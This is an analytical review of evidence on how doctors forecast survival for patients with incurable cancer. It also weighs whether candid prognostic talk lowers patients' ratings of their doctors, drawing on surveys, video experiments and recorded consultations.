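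Even so, most of the overestimate came from doctors' private forecasts. Median survival was 26 days, the median private forecast was 75 days, and the median estimate that doctors would have communicated was 90 days. The forecast accounts for 49 days of the 64-day excess, and what doctors would have added when talking to patients accounts for the other 15, so about three-quarters of the excess was honest error. The split is rough because the 90-day figure covers only the 232 patients who would have received an estimate, while the other two cover all 300. But if every doctor had told patients exactly what he or she believed, the median estimate would still have been nearly three times the median survival.

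The 15-day difference also obscures how unevenly doctors would have inflated their estimates. Most patients would have heard no inflated figure. Among the 85 who would have heard one, the median addition was 31 days, which is more time than the median patient had left. Doctors would have added at least 60 days for 21 of these patients, and 210 days for at least one.

Doctors in the other 63% of cases were not necessarily being dishonest. Those who were less than 50% confident in their forecast had over four times the odds of refusing to give one, compared with giving a frank one. A doctor who gave the researchers a guess may be truthful in telling the patient, "I really can't say." The shorter estimates are ambiguous too. Doctors who had referred at least two patients to hospice in the previous three months had about 11 times the odds of shortening the estimate rather than giving it frankly.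 Lamont and Christakis suggest that experienced doctors may know that their forecasts run long and try to correct for it. In that case, the figure they would tell the patient is closer to what they expect than the figure they gave the researchers. But the estimate of 11 is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 3.12 to 39.14) because so few patients were in this group.

The doctors were also reporting what they would say if a patient insisted on a prognosis. They may have been more or less candid on the telephone with a researcher than they would be at the bedside, and many real patients never insist. Under a quarter of the doctors were cancer specialists, and the patients had already entered hospice, so the study is weak evidence about what an oncologist tells a patient about to start palliative chemotherapy. However, the cancer specialists did not differ significantly from general internists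 in how they said they would answer.

Many doctors in other studies have acknowledged encouraging hope. *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer* describes interviews with 51 oncologists at Harvard's teaching hospitals, 88% of whom admitted trying to make their patients more optimistic. Most thought that hopeful patients live better and tolerate complications better, though not that they live longer. In interviews with 32 American doctors who cared for dying patients, two-thirds said they present information optimistically when the course of the illness is uncertain.

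Lamont and Christakis point out that doctors would have knowingly given 28% of patients an overestimate of their survival, which is close to the third of patients whom earlier researchers had found too hopeful. The similarity means little, because the earlier patients were mostly wrong about cure, not about how long they would live.

 

Doctors seem to be much better at predicting cure than survival time. The same 1999 review describes a study by Mackillop and Quirt, who asked oncologists first how likely each patient was to be cured and then how long the incurable ones would live. The oncologists predicted cure quite accurately, but they were right about survival for only a third of the incurable patients, and overestimated it about as often as they underestimated it. Poor forecasting can therefore explain why a patient expects to live two years instead of one, but it can't easily explain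 why so many patients in the 2012 survey thought chemotherapy might cure them, since their doctors almost certainly knew that it would not.

### Studies that found little or no bias

Zhong and Lynn dispute that doctors' forecasts lean optimistic. In *Commentary (Zhong/Lynn): Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, they replied to the 1999 review with data from SUPPORT, a large study of seriously ill hospital patients. In that study, 484 doctors had estimated the chances that 1,757 patients with advanced cancer would survive two months and six months. The average estimates were almost identical to the shares of patients who survived that long. When individual doctors disagreed with a statistical model, they were as likely to be more pessimistic than the model as more optimistic.

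The SUPPORT patients were far more optimistic than their doctors. According to *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, 43% of the cancer patients whose doctors gave them less than a 10% chance of living six months put their own chance at 90% or higher. If the doctors' private forecasts were sound, the false hope must have arisen later, from what doctors said, what patients understood, or what they were willing to believe. Zhong and Lynn allow that doctors may have communicated badly, but add that these patients had known about their metastatic disease for more than a month, and that those who never sought out the facts may have had their own reasons.

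Oncologists in Sydney also showed no overall bias. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked them to predict survival for 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer, whose median survival turned out to be 12 months. Exactly half the patients lived at least as long as predicted, so the forecasts were well calibrated, but they were imprecise. Only 29% were accurate by the Chicago standard, and the errors were about equal in both directions.

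A low rate of accuracy is therefore poor evidence of optimism. Survival among the Sydney patients roughly followed exponential decay. If half the patients are alive after *m* months, a quarter are alive after 2*m* and an eighth after 3*m*, so the share alive after *t* months is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/*m*. If a doctor gave every patient the correct median survival time as a forecast, 37% would die before two-thirds of the predicted time and 40% would live longer than one and a third times the predicted time. By the Chicago standard, the first group's forecasts would be too optimistic, the second group's too pessimistic and only the remaining 23% accurate.

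The Chicago doctors' 20% is barely worse than that. A doctor who can tell one patient's prospects from another's should do better than the curve implies, but much of the inaccuracy in Chicago was probably because death is hard to predict. That difficulty doesn't explain why the errors leaned optimistic. On this curve, 37% of unbiased forecasts would be too long, compared with the 63% that were too long in Chicago.

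Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. The Sydney forecasts came from oncologists, while most of the Chicago doctors were generalists who saw fewer such patients. The Sydney patients also had about a year to live, compared with a few weeks for the Chicago patients. And because Stockler and colleagues had forecasts for only half of the eligible patients, they suspect that the oncologists skipped the harder cases.

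The hospice setting may have exaggerated the bias. Doctors who overestimate how long a patient will live are likely to refer the patient late, perhaps only in a crisis. A sample of new hospice patients will therefore include many whose doctors had been too hopeful. Researchers who start with all the patients at a cancer clinic avoid this problem.

The wording of the question probably also mattered. The Sydney oncologists estimated how long half of a group of similar patients would live, whereas the Chicago doctors estimated how long the individual patient would live. Stockler and colleagues concede that asking about the individual might have produced different answers. In the experiment by Weinfurt and colleagues, patients were likewise more hopeful about themselves than about patients in general.

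#### The same clinicians, asked in different ways

A British study, PiPS2, lets us compare different kinds of question with the same patients and clinicians. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022) reports doctors' and nurses' forecasts for 1,833 people with incurable cancer who had recently come under palliative care. The patients' median survival was 45 days, so they were nearly as close to death as the Chicago patients.

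The doctors' probability estimates showed almost no bias. On average, they put the chance of surviving 30 days at 58%, and 60% of patients survived that long. For 60 days, both figures were 43%. The doctors and nurses also agreed on a forecast of whether each patient would live for "days", "weeks", or "months" or longer. Those forecasts were right 62% of the time, but they were too long for 503 patients and too short for only 194.

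These results are compatible because a clinician can judge a risk correctly and still choose a category that doesn't show it. Suppose ten patients each have a 40% chance of dying within two weeks. A clinician who picks the most likely category for each will put all ten under "weeks" or "months", and about four of them will die within days. In PiPS2, clinicians placed 188 patients under "days", but 405 died that soon.

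The categories also distort the count of errors. Clinicians put about half the patients in "months and longer", which nobody can outlive, so every mistake in that group counts as too optimistic. "Weeks" is a fairer test because clinicians can err in either direction. Of the 696 patients in that group, 215 died sooner and 160 lived longer, which is still a modest lean towards optimism.

The lean towards optimism is clearer in London's urgent care records, where clinicians enter a likely prognosis for patients who may be nearing the end of life. Orlovic, Droney and colleagues compared these entries with actual survival in *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life* (2023). For the 27,635 patients with cancer, about 47% of forecasts were correct, 35% were too long and 18% too short. Among those whose forecast was "months", 39% died sooner and 23% lived longer. Forecasts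 were correct for 79% of the cancer patients expected to live for days and 68% of those expected to live a year or more, but only about 38% of those in between.

Over longer periods, the optimism can disappear. In *Can the Spitzer Quality of Life Index help to reduce prognostic uncertainty*, a British study from 1990, doctors and nurses expected 41% of cancer patients to die within a year, and 38% did. They were wrong about nearly one patient in four, but their mistakes largely canceled out.

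*A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) covered 42 studies of clinicians' predictions. Where clinicians had estimated a length of time, the median forecast was too long in 13 studies and too short in five. The pooled median forecast was 44 days, compared with an actual survival of 25, though the reviewers warn that the studies were too different to combine safely. The count of five is also doubtful, because the largest supposed underestimate, 86 days, comes from a Canadian study whose forecasts the review elsewhere describes as overly optimistic. The four studies that asked for probabilities tended to show better accuracy.

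Doctors are too optimistic when they name a length of time for someone with weeks to live, but by much less than the factor of five from Chicago. The optimism is smaller or absent when doctors give probabilities, or when specialists make forecasts for patients with about a year left. Doctors show little sign of getting better at this. Razvi, Chan and colleagues, in *Are we better a decade later in the accuracy of survival prediction*, found that radiation oncologists at a Toronto clinic were significantly less accurate than those in a 2005 study at the same clinic.

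### Optimism without a false statement

Doctors can also leave a patient too hopeful by giving no estimate at all. Stockler and colleagues describe an earlier project where they recorded first consultations between oncologists and 118 patients with incurable cancer. About half the patients received some information about life expectancy, and only a third received a figure. In Chicago, doctors said they would give a figure to 77% of patients who insisted on one. The patients and countries differ, but the contrast suggests that whether doctors give a figure depends a lot on whether anyone asks.

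Many patients seem to want to ask about their prognosis but don't. The Sydney group ran three randomized trials in which some patients received a list of 17 suggested questions before seeing an oncologist. Prognosis was the only topic that patients with the list asked about more than patients without it, although only two of the 17 questions concerned it.

In *Collusion in Doctor-Patient Communication about Imminent Death* (2000), Anne-Mei The, Hak, Koëter and van der Wal observed 35 patients with small cell lung cancer at a Dutch university hospital, from diagnosis until death. The researchers had noticed that after a first course of chemotherapy, virtually all such patients were much more optimistic than their doctors. It was not unusual for patients with at most two years to live to tell relatives that the doctor had pronounced them cured.

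The researchers attributed this partly to how the conversations went, with talk of the prognosis soon giving way to the treatment schedule. *Information from physicians and retention of information by patients* quotes a passage saying that doctor and patient then "colluded in focusing on the treatment calendar". A doctor might give accurate and useful information about when the next course starts, which side effects to expect and when to come in for a scan, without talking about dying.

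*Focus on the blind spots of clinician-patient interactions*, a review of how medical writers use the term "collusion", found that most use it to mean a secret agreement to withhold information. Some use it more loosely, for cases where the patient hesitates to raise a difficult subject and the doctor doesn't raise it either. The Dutch conversations are closer to the looser meaning, since neither side needs to have planned anything.

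Patients have their own reasons for not discussing their prognosis. In interviews reported in *Information from physicians and retention of information by patients*, one man said that doctors can't really tell when someone will die, and that "the physician hasn't got my timetable". Another patient found the doctors sweet and did not want to burden them further. It is hard to say whether a doctor who also avoids the subject has failed to be candid, because a doctor who never asks can't tell whether the patient wants to know.

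## The link between accurate understanding and lower ratings

The 2012 survey by Weeks and colleagues found that patients who gave higher communication scores were more often mistaken about cure. Doctors who turn the conversation to the treatment calendar may get better ratings from patients, but the survey does not prove this, although many readers think it does. The table gives the share of patients in each score band who answered inaccurately, meaning anything other than "not at all likely" when asked whether chemotherapy would cure them.

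| Communication score | Inaccurate, lung cancer | Inaccurate, colorectal cancer | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 61% | 72% | 1 (comparison group) |
| 80 to 99 | 69% | 77% | 1.37 (0.93 to 2.02) |
| 100 | 74% | 85% | 1.90 (1.33 to 2.72) |

For both cancers, the share of mistaken patients was 13 percentage points higher among those who gave a perfect score than among those in the lowest band. The odds ratio of 1.90 sounds larger because the odds of being mistaken nearly double, but the share of mistaken patients rises by less than a quarter. Applied to the 61% of low-scoring lung cancer patients who were mistaken, the ratio gives 75% (68% to 81% across the confidence interval). Applied to the 72% for colorectal cancer, it gives 83% (77% to 87%).

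Most patients in every band answered inaccurately, including those who rated their doctors' communication lowest, so a low score is a poor sign that a patient understands. The link is still fairly robust, since the results were similar when the researchers classified the answers in two other ways.

People usually state the finding in reverse, saying that patients who understood their prognosis gave lower ratings. That is legitimate, but the published percentages don't show how much lower. If each rating band held a third of the patients, about 27% of lung cancer patients who understood would have given a perfect score, compared with 36% of those who didn't. For colorectal cancer, the figures would be 23% and 36%. On the same assumption, nearly six in ten patients who understood would have given their doctors 80 or more.

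### What the communication score measures

The five questions behind the score cover matters such as listening, explaining and courtesy, but not whether a doctor told the truth about cure. One, about getting enough information, mentions the "potential benefits" of treatment. But a patient who wrongly believes that chemotherapy may cure him can't notice that his doctors left something out, so he can honestly say that they always told him enough.

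The questions also refer to "your doctors", in the plural. Several months after diagnosis, a patient with colorectal cancer may have seen a family doctor, a surgeon and an oncologist. She may have learned from one of them that her cancer was incurable, but be thinking mainly of another when she answers. Some scores also came from people answering on a patient's behalf.

A score below 80 doesn't necessarily mean that a patient was dissatisfied. MDedge's *Study links communication, outcomes in cancer* describes research on cancer survivors that used questions from the same standard American set, with four possible answers from "never" to "always". On a scale like that, someone who answers "always" to one of five questions and gives the next-best answer to the rest scores 73, which falls in the lowest band. A perfect score requires "always" on all five. The odds ratio of 1.90 may therefore partly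 reflect a comparison of delighted patients with those who were merely content.

### From understanding to candor

When the survey came out, Alex Smith wrote on the palliative care blog GeriPal that patients might be rating falsely optimistic doctors highly, rating truthful pessimists poorly, or both. Each of these possibilities assumes that the ratings reflect what the doctors said about cure. A later commentary on palliative radiotherapy, *Bridging the communication gap between oncologists and patients receiving palliative therapies*, warned that doctors and hospitals "may in fact be penalized" for informing patients properly. The argument behind such warnings goes like this:

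1. Candid doctors have patients who understand that treatment will not cure them.
2. Patients who understand this give their doctors lower scores.
3. So candor lowers a doctor's scores.

The survey shows only an association between accurate understanding and lower scores, because Weeks and colleagues "cannot comment on what physicians told patients". Elsewhere in the paper they go further, taking the association as a sign that patients see doctors as better communicators when those doctors present a more optimistic view of chemotherapy. In the abstract, they conclude that better understanding may reduce patients' satisfaction with their doctors. Both statements are hedged, but supporting them would require information about the consultations that the researchers did not have.

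The paper also gives a reason to doubt that the scores distinguish doctors who told patients their disease was incurable from doctors who didn't. It cites several studies in which oncologists usually did tell patients this. If the doctors in the survey did the same, most of the mistaken patients had been told too. The doctors could still have differed in how plainly they spoke or whether they raised the subject again.

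Liu, Landrum and colleagues (2014) provide better evidence that candor improves understanding. Using the same national study, they linked 686 patients with metastatic lung or colorectal cancer to 486 of their doctors, who had been surveyed about when they would discuss prognosis with a terminally ill patient. They counted patients as accurate if they expected to live less than two years with lung cancer or less than five with colorectal cancer. Among patients whose most important doctor for decisions favored early discussion, 18.5% were accurate, compared with 7.6% of those whose doctor preferred to wait (odds ratio 3.23, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 7.52).

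Candor probably helps patients understand their prognosis, but even among patients whose doctors favored early discussion, more than 80% were wrong. The doctors had described their general habits, not what they told these patients, and the patients' answers were about how long they would live, not whether they could be cured. Still, a researcher who treated accurate understanding as a sign of having a candid doctor would misclassify most of these patients.

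A weak link between candor and understanding also limits how much candor could lower ratings by improving understanding. Suppose early discussion gives 11 more patients in every 100 an accurate understanding, and that this understanding makes a lung cancer patient nine points less likely to give a perfect score, as in the calculation above. The doctor would then get one fewer perfect score per 100 patients, or one or two fewer for colorectal cancer. The true effect could be larger if candor annoys patients who go on believing in a cure, or if doctors' stated habits are a bad guide to what they said. In either case, the accuracy of patients' beliefs would be the wrong thing to measure.

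Candid doctors don't necessarily get lower scores, even if more of their patients understand their prognosis accurately and patients who do so give lower scores on average. Some patients learn the truth from a candid doctor, and others from a bad scan or their own decline. If only the second group is unhappy with their doctors, patients with an accurate understanding will give lower scores on average, even though candor didn't lower anyone's score.

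### Surveys that looked for the link again

The group behind the 2012 chemotherapy survey ran a similar study on radiotherapy. In *Expectations about the effectiveness of radiation therapy*, Chen, Cronin and colleagues (2013) asked 384 patients with incurable lung cancer the same kind of question, and 64% did not answer that radiation was "not at all likely" to cure them. Older and nonwhite patients were more often wrong. The abstract does not list communication scores among the associations, and the surgeon David Gorski, in Respectful Insolence's *When patient expectations battle with reality* (2013), notes that the link found in the chemotherapy survey did not appear in this study.

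The radiotherapy result should lower one's confidence in the link a little. It looks like a failed replication, especially since 285 of these patients had also answered the chemotherapy questions, and 92% of those mistaken about radiation were mistaken about chemotherapy too. But the sample was less than a third the size of the earlier one. If the true odds ratio were 1.90 and the data were otherwise similar, a study with 384 patients would have a confidence interval of roughly 1.0 to 3.6 and about an even chance of missing the link.

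A much larger study, *Patient perceptions regarding the likelihood of cure after surgical resection* (Kim, Winner and colleagues, 2015), did find the link. It analyzed 3,954 people from the same national study who had surgery for lung or colorectal cancer. Compared with patients who scored their doctors lowest, those who gave a perfect score had 1.89 times the odds of expecting surgery to cure them, and those in the middle band had 1.40 times the odds. These figures are almost the same as those from the chemotherapy survey. CancerNetwork's *Majority of Lung, Colorectal Cancer Patients Believe Surgery Curative* (2015) reports a narrow confidence interval of 1.70 to 2.11 for the 1.89 figure.

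Most of the surgery patients could reasonably hope for a cure, since about 62% had stage I or II disease and only one in eight had stage IV. Yet those who gave their doctors high scores were more likely to expect a cure, to about the same degree as among patients whom chemotherapy could not cure. The analysis accounted for tumor stage, so the link isn't explained just by early-stage patients being both hopeful and grateful. If the same pattern appears in patients whose hopes are mostly justified, it can arise without doctors misleading anyone. However, the two studies aren't fully independent, because they drew on the same national pool, used the same score, and may both include some of the same patients with stage IV disease.

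Spanish researchers found something similar with different patients and a different questionnaire. Lee, Jiménez-Fonseca and colleagues (2023), in *Clinicians’ and Advanced Cancer Patients’ Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity*, asked 986 people with advanced cancer, before treatment started, how likely the treatment was to cure them, improve their quality of life and relieve their symptoms. The patients also filled in a 12-item scale about their relationship with the oncologist. Those who expected more of the treatment on any of the three outcomes were more satisfied. The researchers had predicted that the most satisfied patients would be those whose expectations matched their doctor's.

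Far fewer oncologists than patients expected a cure, but the oncologists were at least as confident as the patients about symptom relief and quality of life. Patients who were optimistic about symptom relief had therefore probably not been deceived, and they too liked their oncologists better. As with the surgery patients, satisfaction seems to be associated with hope in general, whether or not the hope is mistaken.

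### Other explanations for the link

One explanation is that hopeful or polite people may give favorable answers about both their treatment and their doctors, whatever the doctors said. Duberstein, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Fatalism and educational disparities in beliefs about the curability of advanced cancer*, attribute the more frequent belief in a cure among people without a high school education to greater fatalism, roughly the sense that events are outside one's control. Their result suggests that a patient's answer about cure can reflect an outlook held long before meeting an oncologist, though it doesn't show that fatalistic patients also rate their doctors highly.

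Trust could also cause the mistaken belief, if patients who like their doctor hear more hope in what the doctor says. The surgery study offers weak evidence for this. Patients who said the doctor had controlled the decision had 0.56 times the odds of expecting a cure, while those who had shared it were slightly more hopeful. But a doctor may also take charge because the outlook is bad, and Weeks and colleagues found no significant link between decision-making and belief among chemotherapy patients.

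Gorski draws a parallel with practitioners of dubious cancer treatments, whose patients almost always adore them even when the treatment is failing. He thinks this is because they offer unrealistic hope of rescue. That may well be right, but these patients went looking for someone who would offer hope, so their devotion could come partly from the kind of patients they are.

Bad news may also lower patients' ratings of their doctors, whether the doctor is frank or evasive. In the radiotherapy study, when a patient was too ill to respond and someone else answered, the answer was less likely to be inaccurate (odds ratio 0.54), so poor health and accurate answers seem to go together. The chemotherapy survey's adjustment for physical function would remove part of this effect, but it used three broad questions about everyday abilities, which wouldn't detect a bad scan result in someone who still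 felt well.

Smith reports on GeriPal that the oncologist Tony Back thinks researchers asked patients about communication at the wrong time, because nobody is pleased just after hearing that chemotherapy can't cure them. Back would rather ask later, "Did your doctor help you prepare?", and expects candid doctors to do well on that question. The idea is attractive, but the interviews took place four to seven months after diagnosis, so many of the patients had already had some time to look back.

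A Canadian study gives a little evidence that bad news does not greatly lower patients' ratings. Bach, Panov and colleagues (2023), in *First impressions*, surveyed 184 people with digestive cancers around their first visit to an oncologist at a Toronto hospital. On a satisfaction scale with a maximum of 50, patients who thought their treatment was palliative scored 1.15 points lower, after adjustment, than those who thought it was meant to cure, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval 3.23 lower to 0.94 higher). Patients who said the purpose of treatment was unclear scored 3.32 points lower, a statistically significant difference.

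Vagueness may therefore lower a doctor's ratings more than bad news does. But one of the ten satisfaction items asked whether the doctor had explained the purpose of treatment understandably, so patients who found it unclear were bound to give lower scores on that item. The sample was also small, with complete satisfaction scores from only 127 patients. Many of those who believed their treatment was curative were right, so the study compares patients with good and bad news more than it compares mistaken and accurate patients.

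The dissatisfaction behind a low rating could lead patients to a more accurate understanding. Someone who finds the oncologist brusque may get a second opinion, read about the disease, or ask a nurse, and learn that chemotherapy can't cure it. Weeks and colleagues can't test this because none of the variables they describe covers where patients got their information.

Culture may also affect both answers. People who grew up regarding doctors as authorities may hesitate to criticize them, and people who think it wrong or dangerous to speak of death may avoid saying that a cure is impossible. The odds ratio of 1.90, which is adjusted for race and ethnic group, is close to the ratios calculated from the raw percentages (about 1.8 for lung cancer and 2.2 for colorectal cancer), so these broad categories explain little of the link. But the categories are crude, and "Asian or Pacific Islander",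 for example, covers people with very different languages and religions. Culture could also hide part of the link if a group that often expects a cure tends to give its doctors lower ratings.

### How strong an answering style would have to be

A simple calculation can show whether an answering style alone could produce the finding. Suppose half of all patients are "sunny", meaning they tend to give the favorable answer to whatever an interviewer asks. Suppose also that nothing a doctor says about prognosis affects the doctor's rating, and that within each half, patients' beliefs about cure are unrelated to the ratings they give.

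Suppose that, among 100 sunny patients, 85% answer inaccurately about cure and 60% give their doctors perfect scores, while among 100 other patients the figures are 65% and 35%. Suppose also that accuracy and scores are unrelated within each group. Of the 95 people who give a perfect score, 51 sunny patients and about 23 others are inaccurate, or 78%. Of the 105 who give lower scores, 34 sunny patients and about 42 others are inaccurate, or 73%. Patients who give perfect scores are more often mistaken, with an odds ratio of 1.3, even though candor plays no part in the example. The table adds two stronger versions.

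| Answering style | Inaccurate: sunny, others | Perfect score: sunny, others | Resulting odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 85%, 65% | 60%, 35% | 1.3 |
| Halfway | 90%, 57.5% | 62.5%, 32.5% | 1.7 |
| Strong | 95%, 50% | 65%, 30% | 2.3 |

These ratios compare perfect scores with all lower ones. The survey's 1.90 compares perfect scores only with those below 80, leaving out the middle band. If the middle and lowest bands were the same size, combining them would give ratios of about 1.5 for the lung cancer patients and 1.9 for the colorectal cancer patients, before any adjustment. An answering style between mild and strong could therefore explain the whole result.

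However, the trait would have to be strongly linked to inaccurate answers. In the mild version, sunny patients have about three times the odds of an inaccurate answer, roughly the difference Weeks and colleagues found between Black or Hispanic patients and white patients. The odds are nearly seven times as high in the halfway version and 19 times as high in the strong version. The largest odds ratio in the survey was 4.32, for Asian or Pacific Islander patients compared with white patients.

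An answering style need not explain the whole link, though. For lung cancer, the mild version would account for more than half of the increase from an odds ratio of 1 to the 1.5 in the raw figures. For colorectal cancer, it would account for only about a third of the increase from 1 to 1.9, and trust, bad news or candor itself would have to account for the rest.

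## Whether candor itself lowers a doctor's ratings

The 2012 survey can't show whether candor itself lowers ratings. Researchers can test that only if they control, or at least know, what a doctor says. Some have shown people videos of actors playing doctors, and others have recorded real consultations or asked patients about them. In the best-known video experiment, the franker doctor got worse ratings. But in clinics, patients who have discussed their prognosis mostly rate their doctors no lower than other patients rate theirs.

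### The Houston videos

Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, showed 100 patients with advanced cancer at a Houston clinic two videos, each about four minutes long. In both, an actor playing a doctor talked to the same patient, a woman in poor physical condition who had already had several courses of chemotherapy and was not a good candidate for more. One doctor told her explicitly that there were no further treatment options. The other made vague remarks about possible future treatments, including that she might be considered for them if she grew stronger.

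The researchers tried to keep everything but the message the same. Both doctors made five empathic statements and used the same body language. Two actors of similar age and appearance each recorded both scripts. Each patient saw one actor give the more optimistic message and the other give the less optimistic one, in random order. After each video, the patients rated the doctor on five scales, such as warm to cold and caring to uncaring. The ratings added up to a compassion score from 0 (best) to 50 (worst).

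Tanco and colleagues based their main result on only the first video each patient saw. The median score was 19 for the more optimistic doctor and 26 for the less optimistic one. The gap was about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much patients' scores vary), which researchers usually call a medium-sized effect. After seeing both videos, 57 patients preferred the more optimistic doctor, 22 the less optimistic one, and 21 had no preference. More patients also found the more optimistic doctor trustworthy (63 against 39) and capable (73 against 50).

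Each patient's first video was chosen at random, so a tendency to answer questions positively can't explain these results. They are the best evidence that what a doctor says can lower ratings even when the doctor says it kindly. The trust result is especially discouraging for candid doctors, because fewer patients trusted the less optimistic doctor even though he had described the woman's situation more plainly. Before watching, the patients had shown no clear preference for optimistic over realistic information.

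The order of the videos also made a large difference, as the median compassion scores show.

| | Seen first | Seen second |
|---|---|---|
| More optimistic doctor | 19 | 10 |
| Less optimistic doctor | 26 | 17 |

The 50 patients who saw the more optimistic doctor first gave him a median score of 19, then gave the less optimistic doctor 17 (lower is better). The other 50 saw the less optimistic doctor first and gave him a median of 26, then gave the more optimistic doctor 10. The optimistic message therefore improved the median by 7 points whether patients saw it first or second, while being seen second improved it by 9 points for either message.

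Tanco and colleagues suggest that people may need to hear about a painful subject more than once before they can accept it. If so, a real doctor who returns to the prognosis at later visits might regain most of the ratings he lost by being candid at the first. But the doctor in the second video was a different man, so the patients were not warming to someone they had already met. The same team had also found that patients preferred the second doctor in two earlier experiments on doctors' posture, though other researchers have not always seen this preference. It may only be a quirk of how people rate videos, but it does show that a 7-point difference in compassion is small enough for even the order of the videos to outweigh it.

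The optimism in the Houston script was mild. Neither doctor promised a cure, and they differed in what they said about treatment, not in how long they said the woman would live. A doctor who would reconsider treatment if she got stronger could say so and still be candid. The experiment therefore shows that patients prefer a doctor who leaves open the possibility of more treatment, not that they prefer one who misleads them about a cure. One could argue that if a few vague remarks raise ratings by half a standard deviation, a false promise would raise them more, but it might also strike experienced patients as dishonest. The Houston experiment did not test this.

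The viewers also had no way to know which doctor was right. If they believed both, one doctor just had better news. Their ratings may have reflected their feelings about the news as much as their feelings about candor.

#### After a bad outcome

A patient given false hope eventually finds out, and might then think less of the doctor who gave it. *The effect of message content and clinical outcome on patients' perceptions* (Tanco, Azhar and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 128 patients with advanced cancer. Each watched a video of either a more optimistic or a less optimistic doctor and rated him, then learned that the patient in the video had done badly and rated the doctor again.

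The bad outcome hardly changed either doctor's compassion scores. Patients' overall impression worsened by 0.79 points for the more optimistic doctor and 1.17 for the less optimistic one, and their ratings of both doctors' professionalism also worsened. Patients apparently held the outcome against the less optimistic doctor about as much as against the more optimistic one.

One result suggested that optimism can count against a doctor. After learning of the outcome, patients were less inclined than before to choose the more optimistic doctor for themselves or their families. The drop was small (0.29 points on each question), and the researchers report it only for him, without a direct comparison with the other doctor. The experiment also took place in one sitting, whereas a real patient goes through these events over months. Someone who has put off seeing a distant son because the doctor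 sounded hopeful has more reason to be angry than someone who has watched an actor.

### A frank oncologist and cancer-free viewers

A larger experiment in the Netherlands produced nearly the opposite result. For *Effects of prognostic communication strategies on emotions, coping, and appreciation of consultations* (van der Velden, Smets and colleagues, 2024), 1,036 adults who had never had cancer each watched one video, about nine minutes long on average, and imagined being the patient. The patient was a man with metastatic esophageal cancer who had come with his daughter to discuss whether to have chemotherapy. In one version the oncologist did not mention how long he might live, in another she said this was unpredictable, and in six others she gave survival estimates with and without chemotherapy.

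Viewers who heard an estimate of life expectancy rated their satisfaction with the information at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who heard that life expectancy was unpredictable. Trust in the oncologist was almost the same in all versions: 4.19 out of 5 when she gave an estimate, 4.11 when she said life expectancy was unpredictable and 4.06 when she didn't raise the subject. Hearing an estimate did not upset viewers significantly more. Viewers were also a little more satisfied when she used numbers instead of words (7.6 against 7.3).

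The satisfaction question favored the frank oncologist because it was specifically about information on life expectancy, and an oncologist who calls the future unpredictable gives less of it. The trust question did not have this bias, and she still did at least as well as the others on it. The satisfaction result may be less comforting to doctors who sincerely can't predict a patient's survival, since viewers preferred an estimate to being told the future was unpredictable.

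The averages hide differences between viewers. About nine in ten had said they would want to know their life expectancy. The rest preferred the message about unpredictability to an estimate. Viewers who coped poorly with uncertainty trusted the oncologist more when she avoided the subject, and those who coped well with it trusted her more when she gave an estimate. Van der Velden and colleagues had expected the reverse. They suggest that a forecast can make an anxious person feel less certain, because it raises new questions and is itself uncertain.

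In Houston, the two doctors disagreed about whether the woman had any prospect of treatment. The Dutch videos came closer to testing candor, because the medical situation stayed the same and the oncologist either described it or did not. However, the raters were healthy people at home. The researchers argue that such viewers can stand in for patients, and asking them avoids making sick people relive a bad consultation. But it is easier for people to want the facts when they are only imagining that they are dying.

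### Patients and their own oncologists

Video experiments can't show how people feel about a doctor they have known for months. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* (Van der Velden, Meijers and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 18 studies, including several of real patients and their doctors. It found that telling patients their prognosis was either not associated with the patient-doctor relationship or associated with a better one.

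The largest of these studies covered 590 US patients whose metastatic cancer had worsened despite at least one course of chemotherapy. They were much closer to death than the patients in the 2012 survey, with a median survival of 5.4 months. Interviewers asked the patients whether their doctors had discussed how long they had left, and whether they would want a doctor who knew this to tell them. Although 71% wanted to be told, only 17.6% (104 patients) recalled receiving an estimate. Two-thirds of those who did not recall one would have wanted one.

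About half of the patients were willing to estimate their own life expectancy. Their median estimate was 12 months among those who recalled an estimate from a doctor and 48 months among those who did not. The difference was 17 months after adjustment for age, race, religiousness and physical condition. The doctors' estimates, as patients remembered them, had a median of six months, so the patients who recalled one still tended to expect about twice as long, though they were far more realistic than the rest.

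The interviewers also asked patients five questions about their relationship with their doctor: whether they trusted the doctor, respected the doctor, felt comfortable asking questions, felt that the doctor saw them as a whole person, and felt respected. The researchers counted a relationship as strong only if the patient said yes to all five. After adjustment, patients who recalled an estimate were about as likely as the others to have a strong relationship (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.75 to 1.93).

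That interval is wide. If 70% of patients who did not recall an estimate had a strong relationship with their doctor, an odds ratio of 0.75 would mean that 64% of those who did recall one had a strong relationship, and a ratio of 1.93 would mean 82%. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a modest penalty for candor to a sizable benefit.

The all-or-nothing measure could also miss a small penalty for candor. A woman who trusted her doctor completely before hearing that she had six months to live, and slightly less afterwards, could still say yes to all five questions. On a 0-to-100 communication score, she might have changed her answers from "always" to "usually", which would lower the doctor's score below 100.

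Relying on patients' memories is another weakness. In the Toronto study of first consultations, doctors said they had discussed prognosis with 65 patients, but 22 of them said it had not come up. If patients who dislike their doctor are more likely to forget or dispute what they were told, those who recall a prognosis will be more satisfied than the whole group who were given one. The doctors may also have been more willing to give an estimate to patients they got on well with. The paper on the 590 patients acknowledges that the patients who have these conversations may be those who were unlikely to take them badly.

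#### Recorded consultations

In *Impact of Prognostic Discussions on the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Fenton, Duberstein and colleagues (2018) dealt with several of these problems by recording patients' visits. They followed 265 patients with advanced cancer and their 38 oncologists in western New York and northern California. Trained students listened to one recorded visit per patient and scored how much the patient and doctor discussed topics such as curability, the chance that treatment would work, and a change to palliative care. Scores could range from 0 to 45, and each relevant statement or question added about 1.6 points.

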